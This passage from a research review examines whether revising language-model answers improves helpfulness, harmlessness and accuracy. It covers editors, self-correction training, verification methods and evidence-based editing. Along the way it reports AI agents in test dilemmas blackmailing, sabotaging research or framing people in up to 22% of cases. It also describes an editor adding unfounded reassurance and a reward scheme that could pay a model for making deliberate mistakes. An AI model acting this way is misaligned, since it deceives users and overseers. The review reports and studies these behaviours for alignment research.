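One of the paper's examples suggests that editing can also make an answer less honest. A user mentions having built a shelf from odd parts. The draft, by Llama 2 70B, congratulates the user and offers help with any concerns about stability or durability. The 13-billion-parameter editor makes the answer warmer. It keeps the congratulations but no longer mentions stability as a possible concern, and it adds, without grounds, that it is sure the shelf will be sturdy.

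Ji and colleagues also compared the editor with prompts. They gave models the Constitutional AI instructions, or a self-critique prompt, and measured the net gain over the draft in the same way:

| Drafting model | Measure | Constitutional AI prompts | Self-critique | Aligner 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Helpfulness | 20.0% | 26.6% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4 | Harmlessness | 9.7% | 15.3% | 26.9% |
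| Alpaca2 7B | Helpfulness | 20.0% | 30.1% | 36.6% |
| Alpaca2 7B | Harmlessness | 24.1% | 14.4% | 58.9% |
| Beaver 7B | Helpfulness | 5.0% | 12.8% | 15.4% |
| Beaver 7B | Harmlessness | 7.7% | −11.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | Helpfulness | −0.5% | 15.0% | 17.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | Harmlessness | 27.4% | 11.1% | 19.5% |

The editor came first in six of the eight rows, but it's less clear that training an editor made the difference. Much of Aligner's training data came from GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and people, so it could revise a weak model's answers using what it had learned from better revisers, while a prompt could only draw on the weak model's own abilities. GPT-4 didn't need such help, and its answers became more helpful when it revised them itself than when Aligner did.

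### How much of the gain is length?

Judges often prefer longer answers, and Aligner changed the length of some answers a great deal. The table sets the average length before and after editing (the paper gives no unit) beside the 7-billion-parameter editor's average gain in helpfulness on the harmful requests:

| Drafting model | Length before | Length after | Gain in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
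| Claude 2 | 26 | 90 | 63.9% |
| GPT-4 | 80 | 128 | 17.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68 | 92 | 8.9% |
| Alpaca 7B | 67 | 66 | 36.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 263 | 193 | 17.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 286 | 210 | −0.7% |

Claude 2's answers more than tripled in length and gained by far the most in helpfulness. But Alpaca's answers had the second-largest gain while staying the same length, and the two Llama models' answers shrank by the same proportion with quite different changes in helpfulness. Across all 11 models, the correlation between growth in length (on a logarithmic scale) and gain in helpfulness is about 0.75, but it drops to about 0.2 without Claude 2. These calculations are rough because the lengths may come from a different mix of questions, but they suggest that length could explain much of Claude 2's gain and little of the variation among the other models.

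Even for Claude 2, the extra length may have been useful. An average length of 26 suggests many curt refusals, and an answer that explains the danger is both longer and better. The figures can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

Ji and colleagues also had human raters compare answers double-blind. For each of four models, the helpfulness gain they measured was within about two points of the gain GPT-4 measured. That rules out some quirks of GPT-4 as a judge, but people can also favor longer answers, and Claude 2 was not among the four models. Better evidence comes from AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that statistically adjusts win rates for length. Adding the 2-billion-parameter editor to GPT-4 Turbo raised its adjusted win rate from 55.0% to 58.3%. For a strong model, a gain of a few points is probably more realistic than the headline averages.

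Some later work addresses Aligner's practical drawbacks. The editor can't start until the draft is complete, so users wait longer for the first word, and it may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of drafts. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) raises both objections and proposes a small add-on module that models the probabilities of the answer directly, without a finished draft. *Stream Aligner* (2025) keeps the editor but has it work a sentence at a time. The main model writes a sentence, the editor copies or rewrites it, and the main model continues from the edited version. If the editor corrects an early mistake, the rest of the answer doesn't build on it, but the editor has to judge each sentence without seeing the ones that follow.

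### Teaching a model to revise itself

Using a separate editor means running two models. A developer could instead train one model to both draft and revise by having it imitate examples in which a bad draft became a good answer. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this at Google DeepMind with Gemini 1.5 Flash on mathematics problems, and it barely worked. Their alternative, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. At test time, the model had to revise without being told whether its draft was right.

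Kumar and colleagues report repairs and breakages as shares of all problems. Converted into fix and break rates, their results are:

| Method | First answer right | Revised answer right | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| *Self-Refine* prompts | 52.8% | 51.8% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| Imitating successful repairs | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
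| The same, plus right answers that stay right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Imitating pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Training the model to imitate successful repairs made the problem worse. Every example began with a wrong draft, so the model never saw a case where it should leave the draft alone, and it broke more than a third of the good ones. Adding examples of good drafts left unchanged reduced the break rate but more than halved the fix rate. Adding them to the paired answers stopped the model from repairing or breaking anything. Kumar and colleagues call this behaviour collapse, in which the model writes the best first answer it can, then repeats it with minor changes or none.

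Imitation also suffers from distribution shift, because the examples contain mistakes that the model made before training, and after training it makes different ones. In one experiment, the model kept improving at correcting a fixed set of old drafts while getting worse at correcting its own. In a programming experiment, Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 59.8% of another model's broken programs after training on paired answers, up from 47.3%. But when the trained model revised its own programs, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

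Reinforcement learning deals with distribution shift, because the model always practises on drafts it has just written. It doesn't prevent collapse by itself. On the training problems, a model can earn just as much by getting the first answer right and repeating it as by learning to repair wrong ones. SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first rewards only the revised answer and penalises the model if its drafts move away from those of the original model, so that it has to earn its reward by revising. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the revision:

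α · (*r*₂ − *r*₁)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards for the draft and the revision, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. The bonus is α if the revision corrects a wrong draft, −α if it makes a right draft wrong, and 0 otherwise.

This bonus could encourage bad drafts. A wrong draft and a repair earn 1 + α, while two right answers earn 2, so with α above 1 the model would earn more by making a mistake and fixing it. There is little sign that this happened. First answers improved in mathematics and fell by 1.3 points in programming, or about two problems out of 164.

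After SCoRe training, revision raised accuracy by 4.4 points instead of lowering it by 11.2, mostly because the model learned to leave correct answers alone. Some of the final accuracy comes from better first answers. When Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train only the first answer, the model got 61.8% right in a single pass. SCoRe reached 64.4%, which is 2.6 points higher, but the model has to write every solution twice.

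SCoRe needs an answer key or a set of tests to mark every training answer. Nobody has an answer key for harmlessness or honesty, so training a model to revise for those qualities would have to rely on something like preferences. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *ARIES*, trained Llama 3.1 8B this way, using pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same request. For a request *x*, a draft *y* and another answer *y*′, they define

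*v* = β log [π(*y*′ | *x*, *y*) / π₀(*y*′ | *x*, *y*)] − β log [π(*y* | *x*, *y*) / π₀(*y* | *x*, *y*)]

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed earlier version and β is a constant. The value of *v* is high if training has made the model more inclined to replace the draft with *y*′ than to repeat it. Training pushes *v* towards ½ when *y*′ is the better answer and towards −½ when it is the worse one. The model thus learns to keep good drafts as well as to improve bad ones, which imitating repairs alone did not teach. Zeng and colleagues combine this with a standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), that improves first answers. The trained model then revises its answers to new requests three times, and the best and worst versions, according to a reward model, become new training pairs.

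After two such cycles, three rounds of revision raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 45.0% to 62.3%. Revision barely changed the length-adjusted win rate of a comparison model trained by repeated DPO (34.1% to 34.5%), and its unadjusted win rate fell from 33.5% to 27.8%. So preference training taught the model to write revisions that a judge likes. In mathematics, which the training didn't target, revision added only 1.7 points on one test and 1.4 on a harder one. *Self-Refine* found a similar contrast. Revision had added 12.7 points on the harder test early in training, when 32.8% of the model's first answers were right, but it added only 1.4 by the end, when 48.7% were right.

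### Revised answers as training data

Ji and colleagues also tested how much of Aligner's benefit remains when a model is fine-tuned on the edited answers and then writes in a single pass. Editing Alpaca 7B's answers made them 36.6% more helpful and 58.9% more harmless, measured by net win rate. Fine-tuning Alpaca on edited answers made it 14.0% more helpful and 63.7% more harmless, which preserved all of the gain in harmlessness but less than half of the gain in helpfulness.

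Ji and colleagues also trained Alpaca to prefer the edited answer over the draft, using two common methods. Harmlessness rose by about as much, but helpfulness fell by 38.9% with one method and 51.3% with the other, relative to the original model. They attribute the drop in helpfulness to a drift towards cautious answers with little information.

Constitutional AI uses revised answers only in the first stage of training. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with a helpful model's answers to ordinary requests to keep it useful. The fine-tuned model was still less helpful than both models trained on human feedback. In the second stage, it wrote two answers to each harmful request, another model chose between them according to a principle, and reinforcement learning trained it to write answers more like the chosen ones.

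Crowdworkers found the final model significantly more harmless than either the model trained on revisions alone or the one trained on human ratings of harm, and it was almost never evasive. Bai and colleagues used training on revisions mainly to give reinforcement learning a better starting point, so we can't tell from this comparison how well reinforcement learning would have worked without it. Models given too much reinforcement learning became harsh or fell back on stock phrases. One, asked whether white people are superior, correctly answered no but then called the user "valued and worthy".

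Fine-tuning can also pass on the faults of revised answers. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated both stages with Llama 3 8B, using 10,000 revised conversations and then 5,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o. The share of successful attacks fell from 71% to 42%, but the model's score in ordinary conversation also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46 on a ten-point scale, with most of the drop in the second turn (5.28 to 4.28). Some of its answers ended with the same polite farewell repeated many times. Zhang traced this to the first-stage revisions, many of which contained rows of repeated emojis.

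Zhang calls the fault model collapse and suggests that small models may not write well enough to improve themselves. Model collapse usually refers to models degenerating because they train on model-generated text, often over several generations. This study had only one generation, and its data had a specific flaw that a filter might have removed. The study supports checking revised answers before training on them. It's much weaker evidence that a model with 8 billion parameters is too small to improve itself, because Zhang tested only one model.

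### What carries over to unlike situations

Most of these tests used requests similar to those in training. It matters more whether training on revised answers changes how a model behaves in other situations. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied Claude models working as agents with access to tools such as email. The tests placed the model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

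Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation in similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. Kutasov and colleagues then generated new transcripts with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics and openness, and removed the instruction before training. The rate fell to about 3%. The assistant behaved well in both sets, but it explained why more often in the second.

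They got a better result from revised answers to quite different requests. In this second kind of data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. For example, a security engineer for a power grid asks how far to raise a limit on automatic defences that might black out customers. The assistant declines to name a figure, since it doesn't know the grid, and explains what the decision should depend on. To produce such answers, Claude wrote a draft, and another instance of Claude rewrote it with the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution in view. (By then, the constitution was a long description of how Claude should think and behave.)

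Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced the rate of misbehaviour to about 1%, matching the result from 85 million tokens of dilemmas that resembled the test. Rewriting the answers mattered most. When Kutasov and colleagues trained on the unrevised drafts instead, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no such training, even though Claude had been told to follow the constitution when writing them. Skipping a similar rewrite of the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%. These results are the clearest evidence that revising training answers can be worth the effort.

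The effect also carried over from giving advice on other people's dilemmas to how the model acted in its own. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in a broader automated audit, while training on near copies of the test did not improve results on such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included near copies, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training.

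Kutasov and colleagues think the rewritten answers work because they teach reasons as well as conduct. The two sets of transcripts support this, since both showed good conduct and the one with more reasoning worked better. But rewriting can change an answer in several ways at once, so the advice experiment showed that rewriting helped without showing which change was responsible. The quality of the reviser must matter too, since Claude could improve its drafts by reading a constitution, while Llama 3 8B, doing much the same, filled its revisions with emojis.

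In experiments with a smaller Claude model, the benefits of fine-tuning on documents about the constitution and on high-quality conversations lasted through reinforcement learning, and the models that started out better aligned stayed ahead. This was a fairly easy test, because the reinforcement learning itself rewarded harmlessness. Other training might still undo these gains. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewards cheating.

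## Does revision make answers more accurate?

A developer can tell a model what kind of harm to remove from a draft, but can't point out a false claim without already knowing it is false. A model that revises for accuracy therefore has to find the error itself (detection) and replace it with something true (correction).

### Reasoning without outside help

Early reports that models could do both on reasoning problems did not hold up well. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. This sometimes worked. In one problem, Christina invites 16 friends to a party, expects a quarter of them not to come, and buys gift bags at $2 each. GPT-3.5's draft subtracted the absent quarter twice and arrived at $18. On review, it noticed the slip and gave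 the right answer, $24. Over whole tests, though, accuracy mostly fell:

| Model and test | Draft | One round | Two rounds | Revising only until the answer key matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, commonsense questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

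The last column explains some of the earlier successes. In those experiments, the software checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the loop as soon as the answer was right. The model never had a chance to change a correct answer to a wrong one, so revision could not lower its score. On multiple-choice questions, even random guessing would have raised it. This setup has little practical use because it requires knowing the correct answers in advance.

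The wording of the review request probably caused some of the drop in accuracy. GPT-3.5's score on the commonsense questions halved after it was told to find problems with its answer, an instruction that implies there are some. Huang and colleagues also point out that the wrong options in this test are often somewhat relevant, so a model told to look for problems has a plausible alternative to switch to. GPT-4 Turbo lost only 2.5 points on the same questions when told that its answer might be correct or incorrect. But none of the three wordings they tried raised the accuracy of either GPT-4 Turbo or Llama 2.

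Huang and colleagues found a problem in one of the *Self-Refine* tasks, writing sentences that use up to 30 given concepts. The requirement to use all of the concepts was clear in the feedback prompt but not in the original drafting prompt. With those prompts, revision raised GPT-3.5's coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the drafting prompt, the drafts alone reached 81.8%, and revision lowered that to 75.1%. So the original gain came from stating the requirement clearly, which a developer could have done in the drafting prompt.

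### Finding errors and correcting them

Huang and colleagues blamed the models' inability to judge whether their own reasoning was right. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested finding mistakes and fixing them separately and came to a similar view. Models generally struggled to find logical mistakes, even in clear-cut cases, but their performance improved across five reasoning tasks when they were told where the mistake was. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models have trouble locating the first wrong step in a student's solution, even with a correct solution to compare it with.

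Other results suggest that correcting errors depends less on detecting them. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) collected wrong solutions to school mathematics problems from three older models. Li asked each model in one prompt whether its solution was correct, and in another to check the solution and fix any errors. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its errors but corrected 26.8%, while Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. By working through the problem again, a model can apparently correct an error it hasn't recognised.

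Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. In a real revision loop, that model would risk turning every correct draft into a wrong one.

Li also found that location hints lowered the fix rates of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku to 15.5% and 12.8%. Li's models had to locate the error themselves, whereas Tyen and colleagues supplied the true location, so the two findings may not conflict. A wrong location directs the model to revise a correct step. The third model, DeepSeek, corrected 8 of its 30 errors with the hint and 5 without it, although Li writes that hints hurt all three models.

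### People and models under the same conditions

People also revise their work without looking anything up, and it often helps. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, July 2026) compares people and models revising this way, using a procedure called the Human-LLM Reflection Framework. A person or model first answers a question and briefly explains the answer. They then see the question again with an earlier answer, which may be their own or come from another person or model, and decide whether to keep or change it. They receive no other information.

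The first of three tasks was to read 908 film reviews and guess the rating, from 1 to 10, that went with each. The second was to read 709 mathematics questions, each with a chosen answer that might be wrong, and pick which of four explanations best matched that answer. The third was to write free-form answers to 250 questions about the order of events, and a judge model marked the answers. The human participants were crowdworkers without special expertise, usually four or five per question.

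The table gives mean squared error for film ratings, so a guess off by two points counts four times as much as a guess off by one. For the other tasks, it gives the share of correct answers.

| Reviser | Film ratings, error | Mathematics, right | Order of events, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.764 → 1.855 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.011 → 2.242 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
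| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 → 2.058 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.760 → 2.021 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 → 1.937 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
| People, average | 2.431 → 1.997 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |
| People, best three | 1.602 → 1.205 | 90.1% → 92.0% | 49.0% → 51.3% |

Every model's film ratings became less accurate after revision. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error grew by 29.2%, while the average human error fell by 17.8%. On the other two tasks, no model's score changed by more than 1.6 points, while people improved on both.

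People had more room than the models to improve their film ratings. Even after revision, their average error was larger than in four of the five models' drafts. But the best three annotators started about level with Claude and still improved a great deal, so room for improvement can't be the whole explanation. Selecting the best annotators after seeing the results may exaggerate their gain, though.

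Tao and colleagues also had each model answer the questions again without seeing its draft, which shows whether the draft helps. They repeated both conditions ten times. For film ratings, all five models did significantly worse with the draft than without it. In mathematics, the draft made no significant difference for four models and lowered Claude's accuracy from 82.9% to 80.9%. Tao and colleagues therefore describe self-revision as a kind of re-generation, in which the model produces another answer influenced by the first. Claude did significantly better with its draft on questions about the order of events (54.8% correct, compared with 53.0% without it, p = 0.002), although they write that revision never significantly improved on a fresh answer.

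The second-pass prompt probably contributed to the losses. It described the earlier answer as another annotator's, apparently even when it was the model's own, and asked the model to agree or disagree. When Tao and colleagues repeated the film ratings with an instruction to revise only after identifying a specific error, the model made far fewer revisions, and the loss was smaller but did not disappear.

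### Knowing that an answer is wrong

In the mathematics task, Tao and colleagues could also separate detecting errors from correcting them. Their models revised wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, so they could detect errors to some extent. For film ratings, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6.

They then told each model whether its mathematics answer was right, without revealing the correct answer, so the model no longer had to detect its own errors. A model that rules out its wrong first choice and guesses among the other three options will be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its wrong answers and Claude 37.2%, while GPT-4o was at chance with 33.4%. Mistral and Llama corrected only about 17%, much worse than guessing. Perhaps they often repeated the same wrong option or chose another that looked plausible.

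Accuracy still rose for all five models compared with ordinary self-revision, by 1.1 to 7.4 points. The models kept at least 97% of the answers known to be right, which was the main benefit for the weaker ones. The answer key in Huang and colleagues' experiments was so valuable for the same reason. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, neither detecting errors nor correcting them was the bottleneck for every model and task.

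### Is new information necessary?

Tao and colleagues make a more general claim as well. They argue that a model with nothing but its own draft can't reduce its uncertainty about the right answer, because no new information has come in. They measure the gain from revision in bits. In the mathematics task, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of ten runs in which the model gives the right answer before and after revision. The gain is

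Δ*I* = log₂ *p*₂ − log₂ *p*₁

A model that goes from eight right answers in ten runs to nine gains 0.17 bits. For film ratings, the gain is ½ log₂(*E*₁/*E*₂), where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the errors before and after revision. The errors in the table give a loss of 0.18 bits for Claude and a gain of 0.14 bits for the average person.

The measure puts both tasks on one scale, but it is calculated from accuracy and error, so it adds no evidence beyond them, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't match their formal definition of the gain, which is the mutual information between the right answer and the revised answer, given the question and the draft. Mutual information can't be negative, so a negative score means only that the answers got worse, not that revision destroyed information in this sense.

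The theoretical claim is true in a narrow sense. A model computes its draft from the question, its weights and some random numbers, so the draft adds no information about the answer beyond what these already contain. But a mathematics question already determines its answer, so the model needs more computation to work it out, not more information. Someone who checks a long multiplication and corrects a slip gets a better answer without learning anything new about the world. A second pass could also draw on knowledge that the model has but didn't use in the first.

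The human annotators had no new information either, yet they improved, so a lack of information can't by itself explain why the models didn't. The annotators may have learned as they worked, though. With 10 to 15 annotators per task, each rated a few hundred film reviews on average, and practice or seeing other people's answers may have improved their sense of the scale. The models couldn't improve this way because they start afresh with every question.

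The best evidence that further computation can help comes from the experiments in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, where models also revised without outside information. Its logic puzzles, on which models rarely broke right answers, asked for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Finding such values is hard, but checking them only means substituting them into the formula. Another test used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems whose answers are much harder to check. Converted into fix and break rates, the results are:

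| Model | Formulas, right | Fix / break rate | Expert questions, right | Fix / break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 50% / 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 10% / 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% / 0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% / 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 68% / 1% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 17% / 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 58% / 1% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 19% / 52% |

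On the formulas, the models also corrected at least half of their wrong answers, as we would expect if they were checking them. There was no comparison with solving the formula again from scratch, so some of the corrections may come just from having another attempt. But a model that only tried again would probably have changed more of its right answers to wrong ones.

Scores also rose on the expert questions, but there all four models abandoned more than half of their right answers. They still gained overall only because so few of their drafts were right. If the questions have about five options each, random guessing would score around 20%, so part of the gain may come from replacing tempting wrong answers with arbitrary ones.

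The same study also tested a varied set of reasoning tasks. Two judge models rated how easy the answers to each task were to check, and revision tended to help more on tasks with easier-to-check answers (a correlation of 0.65). This helps to reconcile the results with Tao and colleagues' findings, because a model can't check a film rating by substituting it into a formula.

Whether a model can correct its own answers also depends on its training. SCoRe used reinforcement learning to teach a model to improve its own mathematics answers without external feedback. *AhaPro*, a benchmark published in November 2026, still summarises earlier work as showing that self-correction is unreliable without such feedback. That is fair for older models that were only prompted to correct themselves, but it doesn't apply to all revision.

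It's harder to know how well the negative results apply to current models. Tao and colleagues mainly tested five models from 2024 and early 2025. They repeated only the mathematics task with newer models, and revision lowered accuracy slightly, from 96.8% to 96.4% for GPT-5-mini and from 84.2% to 83.1% for GPT-5.2. Models that check their work before answering may leave fewer errors for revision to catch. Gemini Pro, the strongest model in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, improved on every test, but usually by less than the others.

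### Checking one claim at a time

A long answer contains many claims, and a model may know that one of them is false even though it wrote it. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tried to make use of this knowledge. (A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement by a model.) Their method has four steps, all carried out by the same model:

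1. The model writes a draft. Asked for politicians born in New York, it lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the claims, such as where Hillary Clinton was born.
3. It answers the questions. Clinton was born in Chicago, Trump in New York and Bloomberg in Boston.
4. It writes a new answer that takes these facts into account, leaving out Clinton and Bloomberg.

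In the third step, the model preferably doesn't see the draft. A language model tends to repeat what is in its context, so if the draft gives New York as Clinton's birthplace, the model is more likely to give it again. The most thorough version also puts each question in a separate prompt, so that the answers can't influence each other. An optional step compares each answer with the draft and marks inconsistencies before the model rewrites the draft.

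The wording of the questions matters for a similar reason. The model tends to agree with whatever a question suggests, so "Where was she born?" works better than "Was she born in New York?" On a difficult set of list questions, 22% of the items in the final answers were right with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method on Llama 65B, without a search engine. Only about 17% of the names in its drafts for questions like the one about politicians were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. The two figures measure different tasks, and recalling a suitable name is harder than recalling where a named person was born. The method works because the model can check a name more reliably than it can come up with one.

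In the main experiments, revision improved accuracy more when the model answered its questions without seeing the draft. The share of correct names rose from 17% to 29% when the model wrote and answered the questions in one go with the draft in view, and to 36% when it answered them without the draft. For biographies, an automatic fact-checker found support for 55.9% of the claims in the drafts. This rose to 60.8% with the draft in view, 63.7% when the model answered the questions separately, and 71.4% with the extra comparison step.

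Some of this improvement came from saying less. The average list went from 2.95 wrong names to 0.68, but also from 0.59 right names to 0.38, so the model lost about a third of its correct answers. The biographies shrank from 16.6 claims to 12.3, which works out to roughly half as many unsupported claims but only about 5% fewer supported ones. On a set of questions with several short answers, the method also added correct answers, raising the share the model found from 38% to 46%.

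These improvements came without new information, which counts against the claim that a model needs it to make its answers more accurate. Still, the method can only bring out information already in the model. Perplexity AI's system, which looks things up, remained better on very rare facts.

George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, applied a similar idea to research summaries at Elicit, which makes a research assistant. A model wrote a summary with citations from a question and the abstracts of eight papers. It then checked each sentence separately against the abstracts that sentence cited, and used the criticisms of unsupported sentences to rewrite the summary. One summary stated that certain family doctors had obtained shorter waiting times for their patients, but the abstract said only that the study had investigated whether they did. Removing such a claim makes the summary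 more honest even if the claim is true.

When GPT-4 used ordinary self-revision, reviewing its whole summary at once and rewriting it, the average number of detected hallucinations rose from 1.55 to 2.13. With separate checks, the average fell from 1.26 to 0.69. The starting points differ, so these probably aren't the same runs, but the directions are clear. GPT-4 had the abstracts in both cases, but with separate checks it compared one sentence with one or two sources instead of looking over everything together.

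George and Stuhlmüller read about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts. They agreed with it every time it labelled a claim supported, but only 66% of the time when it labelled one unsupported, so they multiplied the counts of unsupported claims by two thirds. This gives a fall from 0.84 to 0.46 per summary. The true improvement may be smaller, because the same kind of automatic check both guided the revision and counted the remaining errors, as in Kim and colleagues' jailbreak experiment.

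### Bringing in evidence

If a model doesn't know the truth, it needs an outside source to correct its draft. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) uses web search for this. A model reads the draft and writes questions about everything that needs support. For each question, the system retrieves web pages and keeps the most relevant passage. The model then checks whether the passage and the draft imply different answers to the question. If they do, it identifies the words that need to change and edits as little as possible. It works through the passages one at a time, then attaches up to five of them as evidence.

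As in Chain-of-Verification, neutral questions worked better than the draft's own words. One draft stated that California produces the most peaches. Searching for that sentence found an article repeating the claim, while searching with the question of which state produces the most peaches found a newer article that named South Carolina.

An editor can make any text perfectly supported by replacing it with a copy of the source. Gao and colleagues therefore had people judge whether each edit also preserved what the original text was meant to convey. They compared RARR with EFEC, an earlier editor trained on Wikipedia passages, and gave both the same evidence:

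| Text | Editor | Sentences with support | Intent fully preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | RARR | 35.4% → 43.4% | 90.0% |
| Factual answers | EFEC | 35.4% → 48.3% | 16.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | RARR | 24.5% → 31.5% | 92.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | EFEC | 24.5% → 51.7% | 6.0% |
| Replies in a conversation | RARR | 13.2% → 28.3% | 95.6% |
| Replies in a conversation | EFEC | 13.2% → 48.7% | 39.7% |

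EFEC does better than RARR on support alone, but often by cutting a passage down to a single sentence. A draft on an Indian pay commission named its chairman and gave the years it began and reported. EFEC kept only the year it began, while RARR kept the whole passage and corrected the year of the report from 2016 to 2015. RARR's caution left most sentences unsupported, partly because it tends to leave a claim unchanged when it finds no evidence for or against it.

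A sentence that a source supports can also be false. In one case, a draft correctly said that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. RARR found a page advertising repeats on another channel, MeTV, and changed the text to say that the series had aired there from 1988 to 1992. In another, a draft said that Homer Simpson has five fingers and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number of fingers to four but left the conclusion unchanged, so the argument no longer made sense.

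Gao and colleagues had a model extract a final answer from each text before and after editing. Accuracy rose by about 5% on factual questions, but on questions that needed a chain of reasoning it fell with every editor they tried, by up to 2.6%.

*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses the evidence more systematically. The system splits an answer into short claims, searches for passages about each, and estimates how likely every passage is to support or contradict every claim. It combines these estimates into a probability that each claim is true. The reviser then receives the claims that are probably false, with the relevant passages, and a list of claims to remove because the system could neither confirm nor refute them. The system accepts the new version only if it scores higher than the previous one.

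Four models revised a set of explanations from the forum Reddit, half of which contained deliberately inserted errors. The share of supported claims rose by an average of 21 percentage points when the models had evidence to use, but it also rose by 17 points when they revised from memory alone. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that the models did well from memory because they had seen similar Reddit posts in training. Another likely reason is that the models were mostly correcting other writers' mistakes, which they might not have made themselves.

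Evidence mattered more for biographies and history answers. With FactCorrector, all four models made biographies written by ChatGPT substantially more accurate, while two of them made the biographies less accurate when revising from memory. The draft history answers were already about 89% supported or better, and FactCorrector changed their scores very little. When gpt-oss-120b revised its history answers from memory, it lost roughly 40% of its score.

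Revision can make answers less accurate by changing claims that were already true. In one test, models revised 100 true claims, and a judge model checked whether each claim kept its meaning. When revising from memory, Mixtral preserved the meaning of 30% of the claims, and Llama 3.3 and Granite preserved 17% each. With FactCorrector, which revises using evidence, the figures were 87% for Mixtral, 60% for Llama and 78% for Granite.

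FactCorrector uses the same method to criticise the draft and to score the result, so its gains may be somewhat inflated. A small human study provides an independent check on 30 answers, which averaged 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 right ones. The system corrected 67.4% of the wrong claims and failed to preserve 27.7% of the right ones, or about 1.6 repairs and 1.2 losses per answer. The reviser may have left out the lost claims rather than made them false. But a reader who needed that information is still worse off, and a score based only on the share of supported claims doesn't reflect the loss.

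## Does rewriting preserve how certain a text sounds and what it argues?

A reviser can keep every fact in a text and still change how certain it sounds. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a chest X-ray report. The radiologist noticed extra empty space behind the breastbone and wrote that chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), among other diagnoses, was possibly the cause. When the small model Qwen3 8B paraphrased the sentence, it dropped the "possibly" and attributed the space to COPD.

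The patient may well have COPD, but the paraphrase is still less honest than the original because it sounds more certain than the evidence justifies. The model didn't have the X-ray, only the radiologist's sentence, which supports only the possibility of COPD. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treating COPD too early.

### Measuring certainty distortion

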